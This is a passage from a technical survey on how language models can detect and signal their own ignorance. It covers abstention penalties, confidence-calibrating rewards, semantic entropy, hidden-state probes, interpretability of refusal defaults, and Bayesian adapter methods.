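The check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. GPT-5's accuracy fell by 7 percentage points, but the scores imply that its wrong answers fell from about 44% of all questions to about 14%. With a stated penalty of 1, the check raised every model's score. Stating the penalty also helped on its own, most of all for Grok 4, whose score without the check rose from 0.02 to 0.22.

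The check also raised GPT-5's score under a hidden penalty of 1, from 0.05 to 0.28. So most of the incentive to adopt the check comes from the penalty itself, and stating the penalty mainly lets a model adapt to it. The check also improved scores under an open rubric with no penalty, but there Kalai and colleagues had the model pick the better of its two answers when they disagreed, instead of abstaining.

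Although the prompt stated the rule, all four models scored below zero without the check at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right. With one exception, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. Changing the instructions at test time evidently isn't sufficient, which is a reason to put the penalty into training.

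### Penalties during training

In GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers to the same question, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If right answers get a high reward and all other responses get the same low one, abstaining is never rewarded more than a false answer.

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared a right-or-wrong reward with one that gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. Abstention by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct soon fell almost to zero under the right-or-wrong reward, but not under the three-valued one. This is more direct evidence for the incentive view than the audit provides, because the model and the training method were the same and only the reward differed.

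On the CRAG benchmark, with retrieved documents to consult, Llama hallucinated on 43.5% of questions before training, 39.5% after right-or-wrong training and 19.4% after three-valued training. Accuracy was lower after three-valued training, at 56.6% compared with 60.3% after right-or-wrong training. Without documents, three-valued training gave an average hallucination rate of 20.5% and an average accuracy of 31.0% over four benchmarks, compared with 63.3% and 36.7% for right-or-wrong training.

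A fixed penalty of 1 trains a model for a threshold of 50%, which is too low for some uses and too high for others. Earlier researchers tried to train a single model to follow whatever confidence target the prompt stated, but its hallucination rate hardly changed with the target. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to the way GRPO, after subtracting the group's average reward, divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Suppose a group contains three wrong answers and one abstention. With a penalty of 1 the rewards are −1, −1, −1 and 0, and with a penalty of 9 they are −9, −9, −9 and 0. After the division, the abstention gets 1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58 in both cases, so the size of the penalty has no effect.

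He and colleagues left out the division. To stop the large penalties at high targets from dominating, they gradually scaled down all the rewards at those targets, which leaves the break-even probability unchanged. The resulting model, based on Qwen3-4B-Base, did respond to the prompt. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, its abstention rate over eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%.

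That average is still short of 90%, and results differed widely between subjects. On competition mathematics, wrong answers disappeared much faster than right ones as the target rose, and accuracy generally met the target. On a verified version of SimpleQA, accuracy fell short of the target by 38 percentage points on average, barely better than the 39 points for a model trained with right-or-wrong rewards. He and colleagues attribute errors on such questions to missing knowledge, but a model that lacks the facts should abstain on nearly all of these questions. The method is therefore weakest on arbitrary facts, which are a main source of hallucination according to the theory of pretraining.

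Penalties can also make a model abstain too much. If answering everything loses points on average, the model can improve its score fastest by abstaining more on every question, including those it can answer. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that under certain conditions this can continue until the model answers almost nothing. As the model answers less often, training provides less evidence that some answers are worthwhile. Developers often add a term that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, but that pull weakens at the same rate as the evidence. The average reward still rises from below zero towards zero, so the training curve looks like progress.

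In their experiments with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, the penalty took only ten training steps to suppress answers to questions the model could still solve. A single run with a larger model later recovered, and the proof does not cover ordinary transformers, the networks behind nearly all language models. The three-valued reward in *TruthRL* caused no such collapse. However, *KARL* (2026) describes a similar "abstention trap" early in training. When a group of responses contains only wrong answers and abstentions, abstaining always earns an above-average reward, and such groups are the most common ones that influence abstention. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains search agents, counters this by setting the reward for abstaining separately for each question. The reward is one minus the model's estimated chance of answering correctly, and it shrinks when the model abstains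 too often.

### Paying for honest confidence

Che and colleagues recommend instead that the model always give an answer and a confidence, with the threshold applied only after training. For this to work, the model must earn the highest expected reward when it reports the confidence it actually has.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, do this by subtracting a squared error from the usual reward for correctness. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the confidence the model states, the reward is

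$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right. If the model states a confidence of 0.3, it earns $1 - 0.49 = 0.51$ when right and $-0.09$ when wrong, which averages to

$$0.3 \times 0.51 - 0.7 \times 0.09 = 0.09$$

If it states 0.9, it earns 0.99 when right but $-0.81$ when wrong, and the average is

$$0.3 \times 0.99 - 0.7 \times 0.81 = -0.27$$

If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model states confidence $q$, the expected reward is $p^2 - (q-p)^2$. This is highest when $q = p$, and the maximum, $p^2$, grows with $p$. So the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating the probability that it is right.

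The correctness term is essential because, with the squared error alone, a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would earn a perfect score of 0, while an answer with an honest confidence of 30% would earn −0.21 on average. Damani and colleagues show that some other scoring rules fail to prevent this even with the correctness term. The logarithmic score, for example, has unlimited penalties and can still give the highest reward to an answer that is certain to be wrong.

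This reward is closely related to open rubrics. Suppose a user gives the model's answer when the model's stated confidence is at least $t$, and abstains otherwise. The user scores $1-t$ for a right answer, $-t$ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. This is the earlier penalty scheme, rescaled. He and colleagues prove that the squared-error reward is twice the average of this score over all thresholds from 0 to 1, so training on that reward amounts to training for every threshold at once.

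Damani and colleagues used the new reward to train Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the necessary paragraphs. Calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after right-or-wrong training, while accuracy was almost the same (62.1% against 63.0%). The model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence, but this was not the main cause of the improvement. Without the analysis, its calibration error was still 0.09, whereas asking the model with right-or-wrong training to write one only reduced its error to 0.34.

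Damani and colleagues' model, trained with a reward that combined correctness and squared error, had a calibration error of 0.21 on six unfamiliar sets of questions, compared with 0.46 after right-or-wrong training and 0.40 for the base model. They consider the remaining error high, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers. Its AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, was 0.68 on these sets, against 0.50 for the right-or-wrong model. Squared-error training by Wang and colleagues improved calibration but not AUROC, so the AUROC benefit seems to depend on the details of training. Later work such as *RL-ARC* (2026) starts from the same combination of correctness and squared error.

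He and colleagues compared the two approaches on a model with 30 billion parameters and found similar error rates overall at equal coverage. One model stated its confidence only in steps of 0.1, so it couldn't distinguish a target of 0.82 from one of 0.88. The model that took its target from the prompt could also abstain on more questions when the target was high.

### How often current models guess

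The benchmark AA-Omniscience scores errors with a penalty. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, so the penalty is 1. It also reports a hallucination rate, defined as

$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{partial answers} + \text{abstentions}}$$

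This measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one, not the share of its answers that are false.

On the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67, so it is wrong on about 12% of the questions and gives a partial answer or none on about 9%. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 57%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rate, 4%.

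A model can have a low rate without having much knowledge. The small model LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest, at 8%. Kalai and colleagues anticipated this with the example of a question in Māori. A small model with no knowledge of Māori can simply abstain, while one with some knowledge has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

The highest net score also does not mean that a model is cautious enough for every use. If Fable 5.2 gave the same answers under a penalty of 3, its score would be about $79 - 3 \times 12 = 43$. Under a penalty of 9, it would score about −29, which is worse than abstaining on every question. The model might abstain more if the question stated the penalty.

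According to Artificial Analysis, the lowest hallucination rate on the benchmark in April 2026 was 17%, for Grok 4.20, and the highest accuracy was 57%, for GPT-5.5. The October version dropped questions that had become too easy, so the rise in the top accuracy to 79% probably understates the progress. Hallucination rates are harder to compare across versions, but Gemini's 4% rate shows that a frontier model can abstain on most of what it doesn't know. It doesn't show how Google achieved this or how many right answers the model lost as a result.

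Progress has been uneven. Anthropic reports that its model Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions, gives more right and more wrong answers, and has a slightly lower net score. The additional answers were wrong at least about as often as right. Measured by accuracy alone, which counts only right answers, the change would have looked like an improvement.

### Unstated penalties and unrecognised errors

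Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people who use chatbots hardly ever state a penalty for wrong answers, so ordinary tests are more like real use in that respect. A model that abstains properly only when the prompt contains a scoring rule may have learned little more than how to take tests. An organisation that runs a medical chatbot could add a fixed confidence threshold to every prompt, while a model that states its confidence lets the reader decide how much is enough. Both approaches are harder in open conversation, where one reply may contain twenty claims of varying importance. Scoring answers only as right, wrong or abstained also leaves out hedged answers such as "I would guess". Tests with hidden penalties suited to each question could measure whether a model distinguishes serious errors from minor ones, but people would have to agree on the penalties.

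Incentives also work only if the model has some indication of when it is likely to be wrong. The model described earlier attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. It should answer everything if the penalty is below 1.5 and nothing if the penalty is higher, so no penalty can make it withhold only its wrong answers.

The four models may have scored poorly at penalties of 3 and 9 because they lacked such an indication, or because they had one and didn't act on it. The consistency check suggests that both are partly true. It used only the model's own answers and judgement, yet it eliminated about two thirds of GPT-5's errors, so information about those errors was available without changing the network. The remaining errors, on about 14% of the questions, passed the check, and a higher penalty would not help with an error that the model can't distinguish from a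 right answer.

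## The case that models already carry a usable signal

The consistency check that removed about two thirds of GPT-5's errors used only the model's own answers and judgement. Many researchers go further and think that an ordinary trained model already contains information about its own ignorance that a single answer doesn't show. Some try to extract this information by comparing repeated answers to the same question, and others by examining the numbers a network computes while producing an answer.

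### Measuring disagreement in meaning

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used semantic entropy to detect hallucinations in three steps. First, the model answers the same question ten times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary. Second, another language model groups together answers that imply each other in the context of the question. Third, the detector computes the entropy over the groups, using each group's share of the answers as its probability. A more exact version also uses the token probabilities, but the simple one performs about as well and needs only the text.

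Suppose someone asks in what year two countries signed a minor treaty. If all ten answers give 1848, in whatever wording, there is one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is 0 bits. If four answers give 1848, three give 1851 and three give 1853, it is

$$-0.4\log_2 0.4 \;-\; 2 \times 0.3\log_2 0.3 \;\approx\; 0.53 + 1.04 \;=\; 1.57 \text{ bits}$$

Ten samples give only a rough estimate of the entropy. If the model puts 90% of its probability on one meaning, all ten answers will still agree about 35% of the time, giving a measured entropy of 0. Ten samples also can't show more than $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits. If the model is guessing a birthday and the true entropy is about 8.5 bits, the measured value will be too low but still high enough to flag the guess.

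The method targets answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, which Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations. For example, a model asked to name the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D, depending only on the random seed. In tests on five sets of questions and six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.691 for entropy over the exact wording and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the models' internal states. These scores count every wrong answer, including errors that a model repeats in all its samples, which semantic entropy can't detect.

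Farquhar and colleagues also had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people with little online coverage. They split the biographies into 150 claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and measured how much GPT-4's new answers to them varied. This measure separated true claims from false ones better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

Sorting answers by meaning sometimes goes wrong. One model dated the launch of a television service to 1998 in some samples and to 1 October 1998 in others. Both answers were right, but they were sorted into different groups, which made the model appear not to know the date.

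Later results are mixed. *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* reports an average AUROC of 0.770 for an earlier version of semantic entropy on the model OLMoE, but only 0.584 on Google's newer Gemma 4. That test used five samples and less randomness, both of which tend to hide disagreement. But a rival method, which checks whether the samples contradict the original answer, scored 0.707 on Gemma 4 with the same sampling settings, so the samples probably held more information than semantic entropy extracted.

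### Asking the model about its own answers

An earlier approach was to ask the model directly. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, using Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. In one method, the model answers a question, then is given its answer and prompted to label it (A) true or (B) false. The probability it assigns to "A" is its P(True).

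Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated. Twenty examples made it fairly well calibrated. Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them also helped, at least on short-answer tasks. This probably works for the same reason as semantic entropy, since several answers reveal whether the model is consistent. Larger models were better at judging their own answers.

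The other method predicts P(IK), the probability that "I know", before the model answers. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions. They then added an output to the model and trained the model to predict, from the question alone, what share of its answers would be right. On new trivia questions, these predictions had an AUROC of 0.864. P(IK) also rose when the prompt included a document relevant to the question, although the training questions came without documents.

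A model could score well on this test just by recognising which questions are hard for any model. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining data. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's, so some of the signal is specific to the model, but much of it may reflect general difficulty.

They also found that a model trained further by reinforcement learning was badly miscalibrated. Flattening its probabilities by the same amount on three different tests largely corrected this, so the model still carried a usable signal after that training.

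In the tests by Farquhar and colleagues, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.698, well below semantic entropy, but it seemed to improve with model size. Developers have since trained models to state their confidence, using rewards like those described in the previous section.

### Reading hidden states

As a language model processes text, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from these numbers, such as whether an answer is wrong. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. The model doesn't change, and it has to compute the hidden states anyway, so running a probe adds almost no computation.

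In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to predict whether semantic entropy would be high or low. Training requires ten sampled answers per question, but the correct answers don't need to be known. The trained probe then needs only one answer, whereas sampling takes five to ten times as much compute per answer. In short-answer tests on four question sets, the probes predicted high semantic entropy with an AUROC of about 0.7 to 0.95. They did nearly as well using only the hidden state at the end of the question, which means that much of the uncertainty that appears across ten samples is already detectable before the model starts to answer.

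Kossen and colleagues then gave Llama-2-7B passages that contained the answers. Its accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, its semantic entropy fell by almost three quarters, and the probe's prediction fell too, although the probe had not been trained on questions with passages. The good results on a set of biomedical questions were less informative. Even probes on early layers scored very highly there, probably because many of the questions were yes/no. Such questions leave little room for answers with different meanings, so a probe could do well by detecting the type of question.

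Probes also work on longer texts. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.87 for a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.89 on Llama-3.3-70B, compared with 0.71 and 0.68 for semantic entropy. With false alarms on 10% of the correct items, the probe on the larger model caught 70% of the hallucinations, and semantic entropy caught 29%. Adding a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra trained weights, raised the probes' AUROC to 0.90 and 0.93.

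Code is a useful test case because running a program shows whether it works. In *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Klassert (2026) used a single hidden state near the end of each program to predict whether programs written by Qwen3-Coder would pass their tests, with an AUROC of about 0.90. The hidden state at the first token of the response already gave about 0.86, so most of this signal probably reflects how hard the problem is for the model. Probes that read the whole sequence of hidden states were not consistently better. For programs known to be wrong, a ranking of suspicious lines included a faulty line in its top three in 81% of cases in the best setting.

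A probe can use the hidden states of a model that didn't write the answer. *Grounding Probes* (2026) has a second model read the answer and detects unsupported content from that model's hidden states. Its AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.94 on a set of questions from outside the training data. A model that has the source document can compare it with the answer, so this result doesn't show that one model can detect gaps in another's memory. But it does mean that a high AUROC alone doesn't establish that a probe is reading a model's knowledge of itself.

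### Attention and experts

A transformer uses components known as attention heads to draw on earlier tokens. At each step, a head divides a total weight of 1 among the $T$ tokens available to it. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* measures how far this division, $P$, is from an even one:

$$D(P) = \log_2 T - H(P)$$

With eight tokens, dividing the weight evenly gives 0 bits, and putting it all on one token gives 3 bits. The method needs only one answer, over which it averages this number for each head. A probe then combines the averages to predict whether the answer is right.

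On three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, the attention-based method had an AUROC of about 0.90 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, about 0.84 on trivia, and about 0.79 on questions that combine several facts. On mathematics, its AUROC was between 0.77 and 0.95. With Mistral-7B, it scored 0.78 on the questions that combine several facts, while another team had measured 0.70 for semantic entropy. A published hidden-state probe did slightly better than the attention-based method on trivia, at 0.850 against 0.835.

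There is no settled explanation for why the probe can predict errors from attention. Extremely concentrated attention was more common in wrong answers than in right ones, although one might expect a model that lacks knowledge to spread its attention widely, because no earlier token is much help.

Mixture-of-experts models offer another signal. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. OLMoE uses 8 of 64 experts, and Gemma 4 uses 8 of 128 plus one that is always active. If the chosen experts produce very different outputs, this might indicate ignorance in the same way as disagreement within an ensemble.

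*Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (August 2026) tests this idea with a detector called InnerExpert, which combines six measures of the router and the experts, including how similar the experts' outputs are, with signals from hidden states and attention. The detector was trained on news questions from 2024 and 2025, and a language model labelled the hallucinations by comparing answers with reference evidence. On news questions from 2026 and four other question sets, its average AUROC was 0.88 for OLMoE and 0.91 for Gemma 4. For individual tokens, it was about 0.74 and 0.75.

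InnerExpert needs no extra samples, but collecting its signals makes generation take about three times as long. A detector that uses hidden states and token probabilities needs much less computation and scored 0.85 and 0.90, so the gain on Gemma 4 was small.

Disagreement among the experts was also a weak signal by itself. Its AUROC was 0.40 on OLMoE, worse than chance, and 0.72 on Gemma 4. The router's uncertainty about which expert to use scored 0.57 on OLMoE and 0.33 on Gemma 4, so on Gemma 4 this uncertainty was typically lower when the answer was false. The detector works because it learns to combine the signals for each model. The individual scores give little support to the comparison with an ensemble.

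### A default that familiar names switch off

A probe can show that a network contains information, but not whether the network uses it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found a case in which a model does use it. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, they identified features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and then strengthened or suppressed them.

In conversations between a user and an assistant, features that lead to an "I can't answer" response seem to be active by default. Features for well-known people and topics suppress them. When a user asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the unfamiliar name left the default on, and Haiku replied that it had no record of such a person. When the user asked about Michael Jordan, the familiar name suppressed the default and Haiku answered "Basketball". Without the conversational format, Haiku completed a sentence about Batkin's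 sport with "Pickleball", so the researchers attribute the default to the training that turned the base model into an assistant.

To test this account, the researchers activated Haiku's "known answer" features when it was asked about Batkin, and it named a seemingly random sport. When they suppressed the same features for the question about Jordan, Haiku sometimes expressed uncertainty.

The mechanism misfires when a name is familiar but the particular fact is not. When a user asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy did not write. The name had weakly activated the "known" features, and this was apparently enough to switch off the default. When the researchers strongly suppressed those features, Haiku declined to answer. It also declined, without intervention, when asked about a less famous researcher.

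This explains one way a model can carry a signal of ignorance and still hallucinate, but the account is incomplete. The interventions had to be very strong to have interesting effects, and activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to stop Haiku from answering the question about Jordan.

### Total uncertainty or ignorance

None of these signals isolates epistemic uncertainty as the entropy formula in the first section defines it. If a model is asked to predict a fair coin flip and answers "heads" half the time and "tails" half the time, its semantic entropy is 1 bit, although it has nothing more to learn about the coin. Its P(IK) should be about 50%, because half its answers will be right. Semantic entropy measures total uncertainty about the meaning of the answer, and Farquhar and colleagues state that they don't separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. A probe trained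 to predict semantic entropy has the same limitation. P(True), P(IK) and probes trained on right and wrong answers estimate the chance of an error, whatever its cause.

Disagreement among experts looks more like the epistemic term, which reflects disagreement among candidate models. But candidate models each give their own answer to the question, whereas the router selects a layer's experts for their different contributions and adds their outputs together. A difference between experts may therefore only reflect their different roles. *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* treats these measures as stand-ins for epistemic uncertainty, based on earlier results with image models.

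The familiar-name mechanism comes closer to responding to ignorance itself, because it depends on whether the model has come across something before. But as the Karpathy example shows, it tracks whether the model recognises a name, not whether it has the fact the user wants.

Total uncertainty is still a good substitute for epistemic uncertainty on questions with one right answer, such as those in most of these tests. Kang and colleagues distinguish scores for a question from scores for a particular answer. Semantic entropy and P(IK) are scores for a question, so they can show that the model is unreliable on it but not which of its conflicting answers is right. P(True) scores a particular answer, so it can at least rank them.

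### Labelled errors and new subjects

Most probes learn from examples of right and wrong answers. Labeling these takes effort, and the probes may learn the peculiarities of the examples instead of a general sign of ignorance. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) tested this with classifiers that use selected neurons in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The average AUROC was 0.783 within the subject used for training but fell to 0.563, little better than guessing, across six different subjects. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) trained a new type of probe and an ordinary linear one for Qwen3 models on two question sets and tested them on a third. Neither transferred reliably.

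*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) offers an explanation for why simple linear probes work so well. In models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, hidden states for hallucinated answers differ from those for correct ones mainly by a shift of the average in one direction. But that direction changes from one domain to another. A direction learned from prepared pairs of examples was nearly at right angles to the one for answers the models generated themselves, and its AUROC on those answers was 0.477, no better than chance.

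Kadavath and colleagues had already measured the problem for P(IK), and their results also suggest a partial remedy, which is to train on more varied tasks:

| Test | AUROC after training on trivia only | AUROC after training on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

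The first four rows are the training tasks, so only the last row shows transfer to an unfamiliar task in both columns. In that row, broader training recovered a good part of the loss. InnerExpert's results also suggest transfer. After training on news questions alone, it had an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.97 on the four other question sets with Gemma 4. But all of these were factual questions in English with short answers, so the test changed the subject more than the task.

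Another reply is to use methods that don't need labelled errors. Semantic entropy requires no training on the questions, and the probes of Kossen and colleagues are trained without labels for right and wrong answers. On unfamiliar question sets, their AUROC was 0.02 to 0.11 higher than that of probes trained on correctness, although the two types were about equal on familiar questions. Kossen and colleagues suggest that this is because semantic entropy is a property of the model, while correctness also depends on facts outside it. Even so, their probes didn't match the accuracy of semantic entropy computed from ten samples, which takes more computation.

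*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* proposes instead to retrain the probe for each new domain, which takes few examples because the probe is simple. A hospital or law firm can practically do this by checking a sample of its own chatbot's answers, but it is harder for the developer of a general assistant, whose users may ask about anything.

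## The case for Bayesian models and ensembles

The entropy formula measures epistemic uncertainty as the disagreement among candidate models, but an ordinary language model is a single candidate. Advocates of Bayesian methods therefore propose that a system keep several hypotheses that all fit the training data and average their predictions.

Many different smooth curves can pass through the same few points on a graph. They stay close together near the points and spread apart in the gaps, where the data barely constrain them. On the Bayesian view, ignorance always takes this form, as disagreement among hypotheses that fit the data well.

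Bayesian statistics also determines how much each hypothesis counts. The calculation starts from a prior, a distribution over parameter settings $w$ before any data. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior credibility of each setting by the probability that this setting gives to the training data $D$. After rescaling, the result is the posterior, and the prediction for an input $x$ is an average weighted by it:

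$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

A conventionally trained network puts all the weight on one setting of its parameters, which can make it overconfident. Suppose its raw score for "yes" on a yes/no question exceeds its score for "no" by 4, which converts to a 98% probability of "yes". If the data don't settle whether the difference should be 0 or 8, the probability of "yes" is 50% under the first hypothesis and 99.97% under the second, and the average of the two is only 75%.

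Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a large language model. It runs over billions of dimensions, and the network's non-linear functions leave no usable formula for the posterior. Some sampling methods would eventually approach the right answer, but Osband and colleagues consider them too computationally demanding for large models. Even a bell-shaped approximation needs a number for every pair of weights. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2023) points out that a model with 7 billion parameters would need a 7-billion-by-7-billion table, or about $5 \times 10^{19}$ numbers.

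### Rival hypotheses in a small adapter

Most researchers who apply these ideas to language models therefore treat only the weights of a LoRA adapter as uncertain. LoRA keeps a weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and adds the product $BA$ of two thin matrices to it, giving $W_0 + BA$. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-8 adapter has $8 \times (4{,}096 + 4{,}096) = 65{,}536$ weights, compared with about 16.8 million in the full matrix.

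The simplest method trains several adapters on the same data, with different random starting values and a different order of examples, and averages their predictions. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023) did this with LLaMA-13b in *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*. The model takes up 25 GB and each adapter only 30 MB, so a computer can load the model once and swap the adapters in and out. Ensembles of five usually improved accuracy and calibration on six sets of multiple-choice questions.

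But ensembling did not eliminate overconfidence where training data were scarce. After fine-tuning on 411 science and mathematics questions, an ensemble was right 41% of the time, and the gap between its confidence and its accuracy averaged 40 percentage points. A strong penalty on large adapter weights did more than ensembling to prevent extreme overconfidence, and combining the two worked best.

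Laplace-LoRA, the method of Yang and colleagues, starts from one adapter trained in the normal way. It measures how sharply the fit to the data worsens as the weights move away from their trained values. If moving a weight barely affects the fit, the data have not determined it, and the method lets it vary widely. For a single weight, the variance is

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{F + \lambda}$$

where $F$ is the sharpness and $\lambda$ the strength of the prior. With $\lambda = 1$, a weight with a sharpness of 99 gets a standard deviation of 0.1. A weight with a sharpness of 0 keeps the prior's standard deviation of 1, as if there had been no data. An adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model still has about 6 million weights, so the full table would hold 36 trillion numbers. Yang and colleagues therefore approximate it one layer at a time.

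Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *BLoB*, object that a spread calculated after training depends on where training ended, so their method learns the spread during fine-tuning. It stores a mean and a standard deviation for every weight in $A$, draws random weights at each training step, and adjusts both numbers to improve the fit, with a penalty for moving away from the prior. The matrix $B$ has no randomness, because noise in both matrices makes early training erratic. To answer a question, the system draws ten sets of weights and averages their predictions.

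Both teams fine-tuned Llama2-7B on the same commonsense and science questions. Their calibration errors, in per cent, were:

| Method | Winogrande-small, Yang and colleagues | Winogrande-small, Wang, Shi and colleagues | ARC-Easy, Yang and colleagues | ARC-Easy, Wang, Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 31.2 | 29.8 | 13.4 | 12.1 |
| Ensemble of three adapters | 24.7 | 28.5 | 9.9 | 12.6 |
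| Laplace-LoRA | 2.1 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 33.3 |
| BLoB, ten samples | – | 9.4 | – | 3.6 |

The improvements on Winogrande-small are large, and accuracy there hardly changed. But on ARC-Easy, Laplace-LoRA was far better than standard fine-tuning in the paper that introduced it and far worse in a paper proposing a rival method, so its benefit depends heavily on the details of training. Calibration also remained poor on unfamiliar subjects. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned on elementary science and tested on law, Laplace-LoRA lowered the calibration error only from 35% to 25%.

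A later method skips most of the calculation. *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024) turns a trained adapter into a distribution by adding random noise to its weights. It uses as much noise as possible without lowering accuracy on a reference set by more than a chosen tolerance.

### Averaging hypotheses or just lowering confidence

Temperature scaling, which takes much less computation, divides all of a model's raw scores by one number, chosen on a separate set of questions. It involves no rival hypotheses. On two-option questions it doesn't change the ranking of answers by confidence, so it can't improve the detection of errors. Yet when Yang and colleagues set aside questions to choose the number, temperature scaling cut the calibration error on Winogrande-small from 31% to 13%, compared with 8% for Laplace-LoRA. On a harder set of science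 questions, its calibration error was lower than Laplace-LoRA's, at 4.6% against 7.5%. Laplace-LoRA gave slightly higher probability to the right answers on all six sets of questions.

A good calibration score is therefore weak evidence that a method represents ignorance. In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism of the whole line of research. They argue that many of the standard tests leave little room for fine-tuning to improve accuracy. On one test, fine-tuning a recent model raised accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%, so the Bayesian methods served mainly as a compute-intensive way to correct confidence.

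They then compared the methods on harder tests. With few training examples, Bayesian adapters had better uncertainty scores than standard ones, but the difference disappeared as the training set grew. This fits the theory, because a posterior narrows as data accumulate. In another test, they added heavy noise to medical scans. Standard adapters stayed confident in their wrong answers. Most Bayesian adapters became less certain, but temperature scaling again did about as well.

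The clearest benefit came when the model's uncertainty determined which examples it learned from next. The task was to match a plotted curve to one of four formulas. Each system began with ten labelled examples and repeatedly requested labels for ten more. The Bayesian systems chose examples by disagreement, the epistemic term of the entropy formula, and the others chose by total entropy. All the Bayesian systems except Laplace-LoRA ended up giving higher probability to the right answers. The best results came from ScalaBL, Samplawski and colleagues' own method. Because the systems differed in their adapters as well as in how they chose examples, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing by disagreement.

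These gains require more computation or memory. Most of the Bayesian methods run the whole large model ten times per answer. Laplace-LoRA avoids the repeated runs, and in its inventors' tests it added only 1–5% to memory use during fine-tuning, but Samplawski and colleagues found that the memory it used when answering grew steeply with model size.

### A small network that supplies the disagreement

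Osband and colleagues avoid the repeated runs with an epinet, a small network attached to a large one. It receives some of the large network's hidden features together with a random vector $z$, and its output is added to the large network's raw scores:

$$f(x, z) = \text{base}(x) + \text{trained}(x, z) + \text{fixed}(x, z)$$

Each value of $z$ acts as a different hypothesis. If the prediction changes with $z$, more data might resolve the uncertainty, but if every $z$ gives 50–50, the uncertainty is aleatoric. The large network runs once, and only the epinet reruns for each new $z$.

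The fixed part is a random network that serves as the prior. Before training, only this network makes predictions vary with $z$. Training adjusts the other part so that predictions fit the data for every likely $z$, which cancels most of the variation where there are many examples. Far from the examples, the variation can remain because the data don't constrain the predictions there. Osband and colleagues call the design and scaling of this prior essential for good performance.

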